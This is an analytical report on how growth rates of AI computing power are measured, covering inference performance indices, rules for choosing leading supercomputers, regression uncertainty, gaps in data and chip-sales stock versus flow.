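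Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips grows about 4.1-fold a year and their total arithmetic speed 3.4-fold. It expects inference capacity for a model of fixed size to follow the slower of the two in the long run. The bandwidth series covers only separate memory modules, so it omits the bandwidth of working memory on the chip itself. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of a Groq chip whose on-chip memory moves 150 terabytes a second but counts as zero in the series.

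### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which is meant to capture these differences. It compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as their FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI introduced the index because inference can improve much more than raw speed suggests.

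Nine days later, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data. Capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. In agentic work, a model carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running programs and correcting its own code, so its prompts become long.

Agentic capacity per unit of 8-bit speed grew by a factor of 1.77 (4.6 divided by 2.6). Faster memory can explain only part of this growth. In Epoch AI's estimates from May, the ratio of total bandwidth to total arithmetic speed rises by a factor of about 1.2 a year. If the same held in Li's period, larger memories, better links between chips, shorter formats and software would have to account for the remaining factor of nearly 1.5 (calculated here).

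The two totals don't show how much of the gain came from hardware and how much from software. If each type of chip keeps the same score all year, the whole gain comes from buyers moving to better hardware, but if scores rise as software improves, some of it comes from chips already in use. Measurements elsewhere show that both effects can be large. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the investment firm Wing, collects cases in which chips with equal arithmetic speed performed differently after a change to one part of the system. The gains ranged from 1.9-fold for memory bandwidth to 19-fold for software.

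The B300 can deliver more work than the B200, even though the two chips have the same 8-bit speed and memory bandwidth. It has more memory, and its 4-bit arithmetic is 1.5 times as fast. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that a rack of B300s reached up to 2.83 times the throughput of a rack of B200s on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and up to 2.31 times the throughput per dollar. SemiAnalysis calculates that the chips' specifications would allow at most a 1.25-fold gain per dollar, because the faster 4-bit arithmetic comes at 1.2 times the cost. It attributes the rest mainly to the larger memory, which allows more efficient ways of dividing the model among chips. The measured gains are the best results across many settings, so they overstate the typical gain.

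A single index number requires choosing one workload, and the ranking of chips depends on that choice. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a test that instead produces a curve for each system. The test replays recorded coding sessions, with prompts that average about 27,000 tokens, at several fixed numbers of simultaneous agents. The curve plots total throughput against the speed each agent receives, and the ranking of systems can differ from one end to the other. Artificial Analysis repeats the measurements as software changes, so a system's result can improve without new hardware.

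Chipmakers can pick the most flattering point on such a curve. Nvidia claims its GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 on this test. The racks provide only about 1.7 times as many H100-equivalents per megawatt, assuming an H200 needs as much power as an H100 (calculated here). Much of the difference may be real, but the 20-fold figure applies to one model at one required speed.

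Li's result is also limited because it covers a single year, when buyers were moving from servers with eight linked chips to racks with 72. That move, like a new number format, gives a one-time gain, so growth of 4.6-fold a year is a weak basis for a forecast.

### The case for and against theoretical peak

Theoretical peak is a practical metric because analysts can calculate it for nearly every system from the type and number of chips, which are often public even when the owner has never published a speed test. It also means the same thing in 2019 and 2025. A measured speed depends on the model, the software version and the engineers' skill, so a series of measured speeds would mix progress in hardware with progress in programming.

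Theoretical peak overstates what a system can deliver when its network is too slow for its chips. Pilz and colleagues caution that it does not necessarily correspond to usefulness for large-scale training. The same problem affects their energy figures, which divide theoretical peak by the maximum power a system can draw. They found that this maximum is about 1.5 times the average power during a LINPACK run. If training draws that average power and achieves 40 per cent utilisation, it delivers about 60 per cent of the stated operations per unit of energy (calculated here).

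For trends in training systems, the advantages of peak speed are probably decisive, since plausible drifts in utilisation change the growth factor by only a few tenths. For inference, analysts can add theoretical memory bandwidth, calculated from the same parts list. Summit's V100s can each read 0.9 terabytes a second, for a total of about 25,000 terabytes a second. Colossus's mix of H100s and H200s reaches about 740,000, a 30-fold increase, or 1.7-fold a year (calculated here). Arithmetic speed grew 57-fold between the same two machines. In Epoch AI's recent totals, however, bandwidth grows faster than arithmetic speed, so which grows faster depends on the chips and years included.

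## Which systems count as leading

The growth rate depends on which systems are included in the trend, even when the number format and the measure of speed are fixed. Performance grew 1.9-fold a year from Summit, the record holder in January 2019, to Colossus, the record holder in March 2025. Across the 57 systems that Pilz and colleagues count as leading, it grew 2.54-fold a year. Both figures use 16-bit theoretical peak performance over the same six years, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of systems.

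### The 1 per cent rule and the top-ten rule

Pilz and colleagues use one threshold for their dataset and a stricter one for the trend. The dataset's threshold is 1 per cent of the leading system's Max OP/s, so it rises whenever a new system takes the lead. A new system needed about 280 V100s to qualify while Summit led, and about 2,000 H100s after Colossus reached 200,000 chips.

A system counts towards the trend only if it ranks among the world's ten fastest by 16-bit speed when it opens. About one in seven systems that have opened since 2019 met this condition. The table shows how the rule applies to six systems in Epoch AI's public dataset. We calculated the ranks for this report from the 16-bit speeds.

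| System | Opened | 16-bit OP/s | Rank on opening | In the trend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | May 2022 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1 | Yes |
| Microsoft Azure Eagle | November 2023 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2 | Yes |
| Meta GenAI 2024a | March 2024 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 1 | Yes |
| Colossus, first 100,000 chips | September 2024 | 9.9 × 10^19 | 1 | Yes |
| HPC6, owned by the Italian energy company Eni | November 2024 | 5.3 × 10^18 | Below 10 | No |
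| Colossus, 200,000 chips | February 2025 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 1 | Yes |

Whether a system counts as leading depends only on its rank when it opened. Frontier stays in the sample as a single point dated May 2022, although at least a dozen known systems were faster by the end of November 2024. HPC6 is faster than Summit but is excluded because too many faster systems existed when it opened. Colossus appears twice because Epoch AI lists its two stages as separate systems with separate dates.

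The trend therefore describes what owners were building at each date, rather than everything they had in operation. Each system counts equally in the fit, so a year in which fifteen systems enter the top ten influences the line more than a year in which five do.

Pilz and colleagues needed data on older machines to determine which systems from 2019 ranked in the top ten, so they also searched for systems from 2016 to 2018, but with about 80 per cent fewer search terms. If they missed some large machines, a few systems from 2019 and 2020 entered the top ten although they were too small. Those systems would lower the start of the trend line and make growth look faster than it was.

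### Counting only the record holder

The simplest alternative is to follow the single fastest system. Epoch AI's table gives each system's rank when it first became operational. These ranks are based on Max OP/s, so they differ somewhat from the 16-bit ranks used for the published trend. The next table lists the systems that set a new record, with speeds in units of 10^19 operations per second. It leaves out systems that only equalled the record, such as Meta's cluster of 100,000 H100s in October 2024.

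| Record holder | Opened | Max OP/s | Time as sole or joint leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | June 2018 | 0.35 | 33 months |
| Sunway OceanLight | March 2021 | 0.60 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek Fire-Flyer 2 | July 2021 | 0.6 | 9 months |
| Microsoft GPT-4 cluster | April 2022 | 1.6 | 16 months |
| Tesla's H100 cluster | August 2023 | 2.0 | 2 months |
| Nvidia and CoreWeave's Eos-DFW | November 2023 | 2.1 | 1 week |
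| Microsoft Azure Eagle | November 2023 | 2.8 | 4 months |
| Meta GenAI 2024a | March 2024 | 4.9 | 6 months |
| CoreWeave's H200 cluster | August 2024 | 8.3 | 5 days |
| Colossus, first 100,000 chips | September 2024 | 19.8 | 6 months |
| Colossus, 200,000 chips | February 2025 | 39.6 | – |

A straight-line fit to the logarithms of these eleven speeds gives growth of 1.9-fold a year. Leaving out Summit raises the rate to 2.5-fold a year (both rates were calculated for this report).

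The comparison between just Summit and Colossus is affected in the same way. The rate of 1.9 counts from January 2019, when the study period begins. Counting from Summit's opening in June 2018, it is 1.8. Suppose Summit was h₁ times as fast as the trend line at its date and Colossus was h₂ times as fast as the line at its own. Then:

growth between the two systems = trend growth × (h₂ / h₁)^(1/t)

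Growth was 1.9-fold a year between the two systems and 2.54-fold a year in the trend. Over the 6.17 years between their dates, that difference means h₁ must be about 5.5 times h₂ (calculated here), so Summit stood much further above the trend line than Colossus did.

Later systems took a long time to catch up with Summit. Nvidia's Selene ranked second in the world by Max OP/s when it reached full size in November 2020, more than two years after Summit opened, but its 16-bit speed was only 40 per cent of Summit's. Germany's JUWELS Booster, which opened the same month, had 34 per cent of Summit's speed. Meta's cluster of 22,000 V100s, which already existed in 2017, came closer, with 80 per cent.

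Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether these early machines were the largest until 2021 or whether their search missed others. If the search missed many systems of Summit's size, Summit was less exceptional than it looks and growth was slower than 2.5-fold a year.

The record also depends on individual entries that may be wrong. CoreWeave's 42,000 H200s are in the list because the company advertised clusters of "up to" that number, which does not prove that it had built one. The figure of 100,000 H100s for the OpenAI and Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, comes mostly from satellite images and an outside estimate of the number of chips per building. An error in one such entry can noticeably change the growth rate calculated from a list of eleven systems, though it has little effect in a sample of 57.

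### Other rules for choosing systems

The table compares the record holder and the top ten with some other possible rules.

| Rule | What the trend describes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Record holder | The most computing power any owner has put in one place | One unusual or doubtful system can change the rate |
| Top five on opening | New systems close to the record | The sample is small |
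| Top ten on opening | New systems from a wider group of builders | Busy years have more influence |
| Top twenty on opening | Large new systems generally | It relies on systems that owners often leave unannounced |
| Ten largest at each date | The largest systems in operation | The same systems count repeatedly, and a change of pace shows up late |
| At least 10 per cent of the leader's speed | Systems within reach of the leader | A jump by the leader excludes systems that would have counted a month earlier |
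| A fixed size, such as 10,000 H100s | Systems able to do a particular job | Average size hardly grows, even if the industry expands quickly |

If growth is steady, counting the ten largest systems at each date gives the same growth rate as counting only new entrants to the top ten. The two rules give different rates when the pace changes. If owners stopped building, the ten largest systems would stay the same and their trend would flatten. The new-entrant rule would have no new points, and a line through the old ones would keep rising.

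If systems must reach a fixed share of the leader's speed to qualify, every system's status depends on what one owner builds. With a threshold of 10 per cent, a system needed about 2,500 H100s in March 2024, when Meta's GenAI clusters led, and 20,000 by February 2025, when Colossus led. The number needed rose eightfold in eleven months, so much of the growth among qualifying systems would reflect the growth of Colossus.

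Pilz and colleagues do not report growth rates for the top five, the top twenty or any other cut-off. Epoch AI's table allows a rough test for systems that opened between January 2022 and February 2025. The rates below were calculated for this report from Max OP/s, using the table's ranks and excluding possible duplicates. The first row includes systems that equalled the record.

| Rank on opening | Systems | Growth per year | 90 per cent interval |
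|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3.7 | 2.4–5.6 |
| 1 to 5 | 24 | 3.1 | 2.6–3.8 |
| 1 to 10 | 38 | 3.1 | 2.5–3.8 |

Extending the cut-off from the top five systems to the top ten barely changes the growth rate. Restricting it to the top system gives a higher rate, but with an interval wide enough to include the other two. These figures cover about half the period of the published trend, so they are comparable only with one another.

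In this later period the record holder gives a higher growth rate than the top ten, whereas between Summit and Colossus it gave a lower one. An exceptionally large system at the start of a period lowers the measured growth rate, and one at the end raises it, so the record-holder rule has no consistent bias that an analyst could correct for.

### How the number of systems affects the largest ones

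As the number of systems grows, the largest ones are likely to be larger, even if the typical system does not grow. A power law, which often describes quantities with a few very large values, makes this effect easy to calculate. The following example is this report's own.

Suppose there are N systems, and m is the size of the smallest. The number larger than some size x is:

number larger than x = N · (m / x)^α

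The exponent α describes how quickly large systems become rare. To find the size of the system at rank k, set this number equal to k and solve for x:

size at rank k = m · (N / k)^(1/α)

If the number of systems, N, grows g-fold a year while the size distribution, set by m and α, stays the same, the size at every rank grows by a factor of g^(1/α) a year. With g = 1.5 and α = 1.2, that factor is 1.4, so the tenth-largest system would be 40 per cent larger each year even though owners were still building systems of the same typical size.

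If the number of systems, m, also grows, the two factors multiply. A measured rate of 2.54 would then combine 1.8-fold growth in the typical system with 1.4-fold growth from the larger number of systems. The growth of the leaders is real either way, but a forecaster who expects companies to stop opening new sites would need to know how much came from each factor.

The values of g and α here are only examples. Comparing the fastest and tenth-fastest systems at one date gives a rough check on α. In March 2025, Colossus was about nine times as fast as the tenth-fastest system in Epoch AI's table, which implies an α of about 1.0 (calculated here). At that value, the factor would be 1.5 instead of 1.4. However, a single pair of systems is weak evidence, and α may have been different in 2019.

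The formula also explains why the choice between a cut-off at five and one at ten matters little. The rank k affects the size of the systems but not their growth rate. With α = 1.2, the fifth-largest system is 1.8 times as large as the tenth at every date, so the two lines run parallel.

Systems above a fixed size threshold, by contrast, have the same distribution of sizes under a power law whatever N is, and the natural logarithms of their sizes have an average equal to the natural logarithm of the threshold plus 1/α. If an analyst fitted a line to all systems above 10,000 H100s, the expected growth rate would be zero, however fast the industry was expanding. All the growth would appear in the number of systems above the threshold, which is useful to a regulator who wants to know how many sites could train a certain model.

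In practice, N is the number of systems the researchers know about. If their search finds a larger share of systems in later years, N rises and the known leaders seem to grow faster, as they would if owners had built more systems. But the extra growth from a more complete search would be an error.

### Companies and governments

Pilz and colleagues fit trends of 2.7-fold growth a year for company systems and 1.9-fold for government and university systems (90 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 2.2). The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.022). The comparison leaves out company projects that received more than a quarter of their funding from a government, as well as systems with both public and private owners.

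Over the study period, the two rates amount to growth of about 450-fold for leading company systems and 50-fold for public ones (calculated here). Almost all of the difference comes from the number of chips. Measured by Max OP/s, the number of chips in leading systems grew by a factor of 1.83 a year for companies and 1.11 for the public sector. The interval for public systems runs from 0.89 to 1.38, so their chip numbers may not have grown. Speed per chip rose at a similar rate in both groups, since both could buy the latest chips.

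The underlying reason is that companies spent more than governments. Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government systems, cost about $600 million each, while Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in Colossus cost $7 billion. Companies could also expect revenue from their systems, whereas governments were mostly buying scientific instruments with slowly growing budgets.

The growth rate for all leading systems, 2.54, is slightly below the company rate of 2.69, even though companies made up a growing share of the leaders. This is probably because the leading public systems that opened early in the study period were larger than the company systems of that time. They raise the start of the combined trend line, so it rises less steeply than the company line as companies overtake them.

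Growth within each group is also lower when only record holders are compared. El Capitan is 13 times as fast as Summit at 16-bit precision, which is growth of 1.5-fold a year from January 2019. Among companies, the increase from Meta's 2017 cluster to Colossus is 72-fold, or 2.0-fold a year (both calculated here). In both groups, the early leader was exceptionally large for its time.

The company rate is better for questions about the largest AI models, because companies train nearly all of them. The combined rate is better for questions about the world's leading machines, regardless of their purpose. Neither rate shows who uses the systems, because governments and universities can rent computing power from cloud companies.

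### Where one system ends and another begins

Ranking systems requires a rule for what counts as one system. Pilz and colleagues considered four:

- the chips in a single building
- the chips on a single campus
- the chips within a fixed distance, such as 2 or 5 miles
- any chips that can train a model together, however far apart they are

They counted each campus as one system because fast networks can join several buildings on a campus, and counting each building separately would miss some large systems. Grouping buildings within a fixed distance would require exact locations, which are unknown for most systems. Grouping sites by the links between them would require details that owners almost never publish.

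Public reports also often leave the boundaries of a campus unclear. Amazon, for example, advertised clusters of 20,000 H100s in 2023 without stating whether all the chips were on one campus. The researchers excluded systems that probably spanned several sites and those for which they could not tell. One appendix counts 28 such entries, but another lists 36 exclusions.

A system's rank can change a lot depending on whether its boundary is drawn around a building or a campus. Epoch AI lists the Arizona site with 100,000 H100s, which equalled the world record held by Colossus in October 2024, but cites an estimate of about 32,000 per building. If each building counted as a system, each would have had about a third of the speed of Colossus.

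Counting linked sites as one system can change which system leads. Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra across several data centres, and Epoch AI records two clusters of 28,672 TPU v4 chips each from August 2023. Each cluster could perform about 7.9 × 10^18 operations per second, enough for tenth place by Max OP/s. Together they would have reached 1.6 × 10^19 (calculated here), more than Frontier, the government machine that was the world's fastest 16-bit system in late 2023 under the campus rule.

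Counting linked campuses as one system changes the growth rate only if training across sites becomes more or less common. Suppose the largest training runs used one campus in 2019 and two equally fast ones by March 2025. This doubling over 6.17 years would multiply the annual growth factor in computing power by 2^(1/6.17), or 1.12, raising it from 2.54 for single campuses to 2.84 for linked ones (calculated here). The real gain would probably be smaller, because slower connections between sites leave chips waiting for data.

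OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4.5 across several systems too. Pilz and colleagues expect this practice to spread as supplying enough electricity to one place gets harder. They suggest that analysts may eventually have to measure a company's total computing power instead of individual systems. If training does spread across sites, growth at the largest single campuses could slow while the largest training runs continued to grow at the old rate.

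The boundaries used in public data have also begun to change. Epoch AI has retired the dataset behind the study and now directs readers to its Frontier Data Centers database for information on whole sites. Anyone who extends the old series with the new data needs to check that an entry covers the same thing in both. If the old entry covers one cluster of chips and the new one covers the whole site, the switch would look like a burst of growth.

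### Selection rules for training compute

Studies of the total compute used to train AI models involve the same choice, and the growth rates they report differ even more. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) looked at well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. It found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Its best-known comparison was between AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017 that used 300,000 times as much compute.

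That comparison has the opposite problem to the one between Summit and Colossus. AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than most models of its time and came near the end of the period, so it raises the growth rate, whereas Summit lowers it because it was exceptional and came first.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues (2022) used a larger sample and separated the largest models from the rest. From 2010 to 2022, training compute for ordinary models doubled about every six months. Compute for the largest models, which began to appear as a separate group in late 2015, doubled only about every ten months. That group started with programs such as AlphaGo, which already used far more compute than other models, so its starting point was high, much like Summit's.

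In their paper on supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues cite a growth rate of 4.2x a year for the largest models, which comes from a later estimate by Sevilla and Edu Roldán (2024). Pilz and colleagues also give a rate of 4.1x a year since 2010 for notable models, a broader group.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known models with high compute, OpenAI | 2012 to 2018 | 11.5 |
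| Ordinary models, Sevilla and colleagues | 2010 to 2022 | 4.0 |
| Very large models, Sevilla and colleagues | Late 2015 to 2022 | 2.3 |
| Notable models, cited by Pilz and colleagues | Since 2010 | 4.1 |
| Largest models, Sevilla and Roldán | 2018 to 2024 | 4.2 |

The first three rates were converted from doubling times for this report. The rates cover different periods, so the choice of models does not explain all of the variation. Still, the 2022 study obtained rates of 4.0 and 2.3 from one collection of models over overlapping periods. Compounded over six years, those rates would produce totals that differ by a factor of about 28 (calculated here).

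The growth rate of 4.2 times per year is the most suitable of the five for comparison with supercomputers, because it covers nearly the same years as the supercomputer trend and also tracks the largest examples at each date. The OpenAI figure of 11.5 covers a period that ended before the supercomputer study begins. Comparing it with the supercomputer rate of 2.5 would wrongly suggest that the ratio of training compute to supercomputer performance had grown more than fourfold every year.

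## How the time window and missing data affect the fitted rate

A growth rate depends on when the measurements begin and end, and on which systems are missing from the data. Pilz and colleagues estimate growth by a factor of 2.54 a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.35 to 2.74, but the interval accounts for neither the choice of dates nor the missing systems. Their start date excludes several large machines from 2017 and 2018 that would lower the rate if included, and their dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The time window matters most in estimates of all AI chips sold, where growth was about sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards.

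### The regression and its interval

A regression makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible. With natural logarithms instead of base-10 ones, and t in years, the trend line is:

ln(speed) = a + b·t

The growth factor is e^b, so growth of 2.54 a year means b is 0.932. Epoch AI takes the confidence interval from the standard error of the slope:

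standard error of b = s / √(Σ(t − t̄)²)

Here s is the typical distance of the points from the line, and t̄ is the average opening date. For 57 systems, the 90 per cent interval extends about 1.67 standard errors to each side of b. The published limits imply that b is between 0.855 and 1.008, with a standard error of about 0.046, and that the growth factor is within about 8 per cent of 2.54. If the systems opened at an even pace, s is about 0.62, so a typical leading system's speed was within a factor of 1.9 of the line (both calculated here).

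Short periods give much wider intervals because they contain fewer systems and the dates are closer together. If the number of systems opening each year is constant, halving the period makes the standard error 2.8 times as large. For example, the rate for top-ten systems that opened between January 2022 and February 2025 is 3.1, with an interval of 2.5 to 3.8, or about 23 per cent either way. That interval includes 2.55, the Max OP/s rate for the whole period, so the higher rate is weak evidence that growth sped up.

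Changing what the analyst measures can shift the estimated rate by more than its interval suggests. The rate for company systems in Max OP/s is 3.00, 18 per cent above 2.54, and its interval of 2.76 to 3.27 does not overlap the interval for 2.54. Neither rate is wrong, because each interval shows only how precisely the slope is estimated for one set of systems measured in one way.

The standard error also assumes that the systems' distances from the line are independent, which is doubtful. Colossus counts twice because it opened in two phases, and whatever made the first phase unusually large probably affected the second. Systems built on the same chip also tend to lie on the same side of the line, since speed per chip rises in steps while the line rises smoothly.

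A rough correction for correlation between systems that open at about the same time multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of systems in a group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the interval would widen from 8 to 12 per cent either way, and would then run from about 2.27 to 2.85 (calculated here). These values of m and ρ are only examples, since nobody has published estimates of them for this dataset.

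### Why the trend starts in 2019

Epoch AI states that the researchers chose January 2019 as the start date before they collected the data. They wanted the period with modern machine learning methods and the best public information. Choosing the date in advance prevented them from trying several start dates and keeping the one with the most striking rate, but the rate still depends on the date they chose.

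Epoch AI expects that including the large machines of 2017 and 2018 would lower the growth rate, especially in the first half of the period. Adding a group of systems to a regression changes the slope by:

change in b = w·D·d / (S + w·D²)

In this formula, d is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the added systems' speed to the speed the line gives for their date. D is the number of years from the average date of the existing systems to the date of the added ones, and is negative if the added ones are earlier. S is the sum Σ(t − t̄)² that appears in the standard error, and is about 181 if systems open at an even pace. The weight w is nk/(n + k), where n is the number of existing systems and k is the number added.

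Adding five machines from mid-2018, each four times as fast as the trend line extended back to that date, would lower the growth rate from 2.54 to 2.31, just below the published interval. Adding only one such machine would lower it to 2.48 (both calculated here). The effect is large because the added machines are at one end of the period, where points affect the slope most.

The end date of the window also affects the fitted rate. A study that stopped in August 2024 would have missed both phases of Colossus. If each phase were four times as fast as the trend line, these two phases alone would have raised the rate from about 2.44 to 2.54 (calculated here).

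Poor data is a stronger reason for leaving out the early machines than their purpose. Pilz and colleagues searched much less thoroughly for systems from before 2019, and a regression that included only the famous machines from those years would start too high. The main argument for leaving out the early machines is that governments built many of them for general scientific work, not for training large AI models. But purpose alone can't justify the cut-off, because the trend includes later government machines, such as Frontier, that also serve science.

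### Errors in dates

Most recorded opening dates are the dates of the first public report, which usually comes late but sometimes comes before a system is available. A constant delay leaves the slope unchanged, but one that shrinks or grows compresses or stretches the time axis:

measured b = true b × true period / recorded period

Suppose true growth was a factor of 2.54 a year, but the reporting delay shrank from six months in January 2019 to one month in March 2025. The recorded period would be five months too short, so growth would appear to be a factor of 2.72 a year. If the delay instead grew from one month to six, growth would appear to be a factor of 2.39 a year (both estimates calculated here).

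Random errors in dates also flatten the fitted line, even if they average zero, because they spread the points out sideways. If recorded dates typically miss the true ones by two months, true growth of 2.54 times a year would appear as 2.52 over the six-year period and 2.36 over a two-year period (both calculated here). The effect is larger over two years because two months is a much larger share of the spread in dates.

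### Which systems are missing

Missing systems bias the slope only if the gaps affect some years more than others. The bias depends on how fast the missing systems are relative to the trend line at their own dates, not on their absolute speed.

| Gap in the data | Effect on the published growth rate |
|---|---|
| Very large systems missing from the early years | Too high |
| Very large systems missing from the later years | Too low |
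| The same share of systems missing in every year, at random | No consistent effect |
| Coverage improves over time | Too high |
| Coverage worsens over time | Too low |

Finding a missing giant also pushes a smaller system out of the top ten, which strengthens the first two effects.

Coverage differs greatly between chips. Pilz and colleagues compare their dataset with public production estimates and find that it includes 20 to 37 per cent of Nvidia's H100s and H200s, 8 to 16 per cent of its A100s and 18 per cent of AMD's MI300s, but under 4 per cent of Google's TPUs. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and gain from publicising large projects, whereas Google uses most of its chips itself and so has less reason to describe its systems.

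The researchers describe coverage of the A100 and H100 as about equal, but the ranges for the two chips do not overlap. Taken at face value, the ranges suggest that coverage roughly doubled between the A100's years and the H100's. Under the power law from the discussion of leading systems, with an exponent of 1.2, a doubling over the study period would make the annual growth factor for known leaders about 10 per cent higher than for the true ones. A measured factor of 2.54 would then mean a true factor of about 2.3 (calculated here).

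That is probably too pessimistic. Many A100s may be in clusters too small to qualify for the dataset, which would lower the share of chips covered without meaning that any leading system is missing. The largest systems are also easier to find than ordinary ones. The dataset has a known or plausible match for about half of the 25 largest training runs, though only a third are officially confirmed.

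China is the only country with a year-by-year comparison of coverage. Pilz and colleagues compare their totals for China, measured in 16-bit speed, with estimates from the market research firm IDC, which cover all of the country's 16-bit capacity, including systems too small for the dataset.

| End of year | Dataset, FLOP/s | IDC, FLOP/s | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.05 × 10^19 | 7.50 × 10^19 | 14% |
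| 2021 | 1.88 × 10^19 | 1.55 × 10^20 | 12% |
| 2022 | 3.46 × 10^19 | 2.60 × 10^20 | 13% |
| 2023 | 4.18 × 10^19 | 4.17 × 10^20 | 10% |
| 2024 | 1.46 × 10^20 | 7.25 × 10^20 | 20% |

The dataset's coverage stays between 10 and 20 per cent, but its growth rate changes with the period measured. From 2020 to 2023, the dataset's total grew 1.58-fold a year and IDC's grew 1.77-fold. Extending the period by one year raises the dataset's rate to 1.93 and leaves IDC's at 1.76 (calculated here). The dataset therefore understates growth in the first period and overstates it in the second. These are totals for one country, so the trend for the world's leading systems may not have the same error.

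For Google's TPUs, it is unclear which way missing data would bias the published rate. The rate would be too low if very large sites from 2024 were missing, and too high if the missing ones dated from 2019. In Epoch AI's chip-sales table, TPUs made up a steady 13 to 16 per cent of the computing power sold in each quarter from April 2023 to March 2025 (calculated here). That gives no sign that the gap in the records grew in the later years, though it doesn't show how large Google's biggest sites were.

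The clearest gap near the end of the data involves companies that bought many Nvidia chips in 2023 and 2024. Public reports credit Apple with 180,000 H100s and China's Tencent with 230,000 chips of the same generation, but the dataset attributes none of these chips to either company. In March 2025, a system needed about 22,000 H100s to match the tenth-fastest known one. If either company had put an eighth of its chips on one campus, that system would have ranked in the top ten, and the published growth rate would be slightly too low.

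Coverage has improved since the study. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that its newer data on AI data centres covered 44 per cent of global AI compute across 86 sites. This change in coverage is another reason not to join the old and new data into one series.

### Counting all the chips sold

Estimates of total chip sales don't require finding individual systems and have no size threshold. The next table lists several that Epoch AI has published. In the table, a stock is the capacity that exists at a given date, and a flow is the capacity that makers or owners add during a period.

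| What it measures | Unit | Type | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips installed | Dense 16-bit FLOP/s | Stock | 2019 to 2024 | 2.3 (2.2–2.5) |
| Chips from all major designers, published January 2026 | H100-equivalents, 8-bit | Flow | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3 (2.7–4.1) |
| New capacity each quarter, published October 2026 | H100-equivalents, 8-bit | Flow | 2023 | About 6 |
| New capacity each quarter, published October 2026 | H100-equivalents, 8-bit | Flow | Since 2024 | About 2.5 |

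For the first series, Epoch AI started with the clusters in its supercomputer dataset and estimated what their owners had spent on chips. This came to only about 20 per cent of the spending implied by Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Epoch AI scaled up the number of chips to match the revenue, assuming that the missing clusters had the same mix of chips, and then subtracted chips that had probably failed. Because the estimate is scaled to revenue, missing clusters affect it only if their mix of chips differed from that of the clusters in the dataset.

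Epoch AI also tested its assumptions. It changed the delay between sale and use to one or six months, dropped the largest cluster in each quarter, and changed the expected life of a chip to three or nine years. The growth rate stayed between 2.3 and 2.4 in each case. Grouping the data by year instead of by quarter lowered the rate to 2.1, which is below the published interval of 2.2 to 2.5. That interval came from resampling the clusters, so it does not account for the choice of how to group the data by time.

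Epoch AI fitted the line for the second series to sales in each quarter, so the rate of 3.3 is a growth rate for new chips, although the headline describes growth in total available capacity. The rate is much less precise than the Nvidia rate because sales surged in the middle of a short period.

Changing from 16-bit to 8-bit speed would raise the Nvidia rate from 2.3 to about 2.6 (calculated here), so it explains only part of the gap between 2.3 and 3.3. The rate rises because V100s and closely related chips, which count for half as much under the 8-bit rule, fell from more than 90 per cent of Nvidia's installed capacity in early 2019 to 2 per cent by the end of 2024. The rest of the gap comes from the different periods, the inclusion of other makers and the use of sales instead of installed chips.

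Epoch AI's sales table makes it possible to test several windows. The rates below are calculated here from its median estimates.

| Quarters in the fit | Makers | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 to late 2025, including the incomplete last quarter | All | 3.4 |
| Early 2022 to September 2025 | All | 3.9 |
| Early 2022 to September 2025 | Nvidia and Google | 3.5 |
| January 2024 to September 2025 | All | 2.7 |

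The data for the last quarter of 2025 include only about a month of sales by Nvidia and Google and none by AMD. Leaving that quarter out raises the fitted rate from 3.4 to 3.9. Treating a partial quarter as a full one creates an artificial drop in sales at the end of the series, where it has the greatest effect on the slope.

The third row shows the effect of missing makers. The table includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from January 2024, so their addition looks like growth. Epoch AI expects the effect to be minimal and puts these makers' share at less than 10 per cent of production in early 2024, but in its table they account for 25 per cent of the computing power sold in the first quarter (calculated here). If their earlier sales grew in line with those of Nvidia and Google, the rate for the full period would be about 3.5 instead of 3.9.

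### Stock and flow

If yearly additions grow by a constant factor q for long enough, the total stock grows by q as well. Each year's stock is then the same multiple of that year's additions:

stock = additions × (1 + 1/q + 1/q² + …) = additions × q / (q − 1)

The stock of compute and annual additions grow at different rates when the growth of additions speeds up or slows down. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while newly installed compute was 2.7 times the 2024 amount. The next table shows what these figures imply, with the stock at the end of 2024 set to 1 and retired chips ignored. The last two rows assume that additions keep growing at the same pace.

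| Year | Added | Stock at year end | Growth in additions | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 0.26 | – | – |
| 2024 | 0.74 | 1.00 | – | 3.9 |
| 2025 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| One year later | 5.40 | 8.40 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Two years later | 14.58 | 22.98 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The stock grew faster than additions in 2025 because the surge of 2023 and 2024 had made additions large compared with the chips already in place. As the stock grows relative to additions, its growth rate falls towards 2.7 even though additions do not slow down. Someone who looked only at the stock could mistake this fall for a slowdown in sales.

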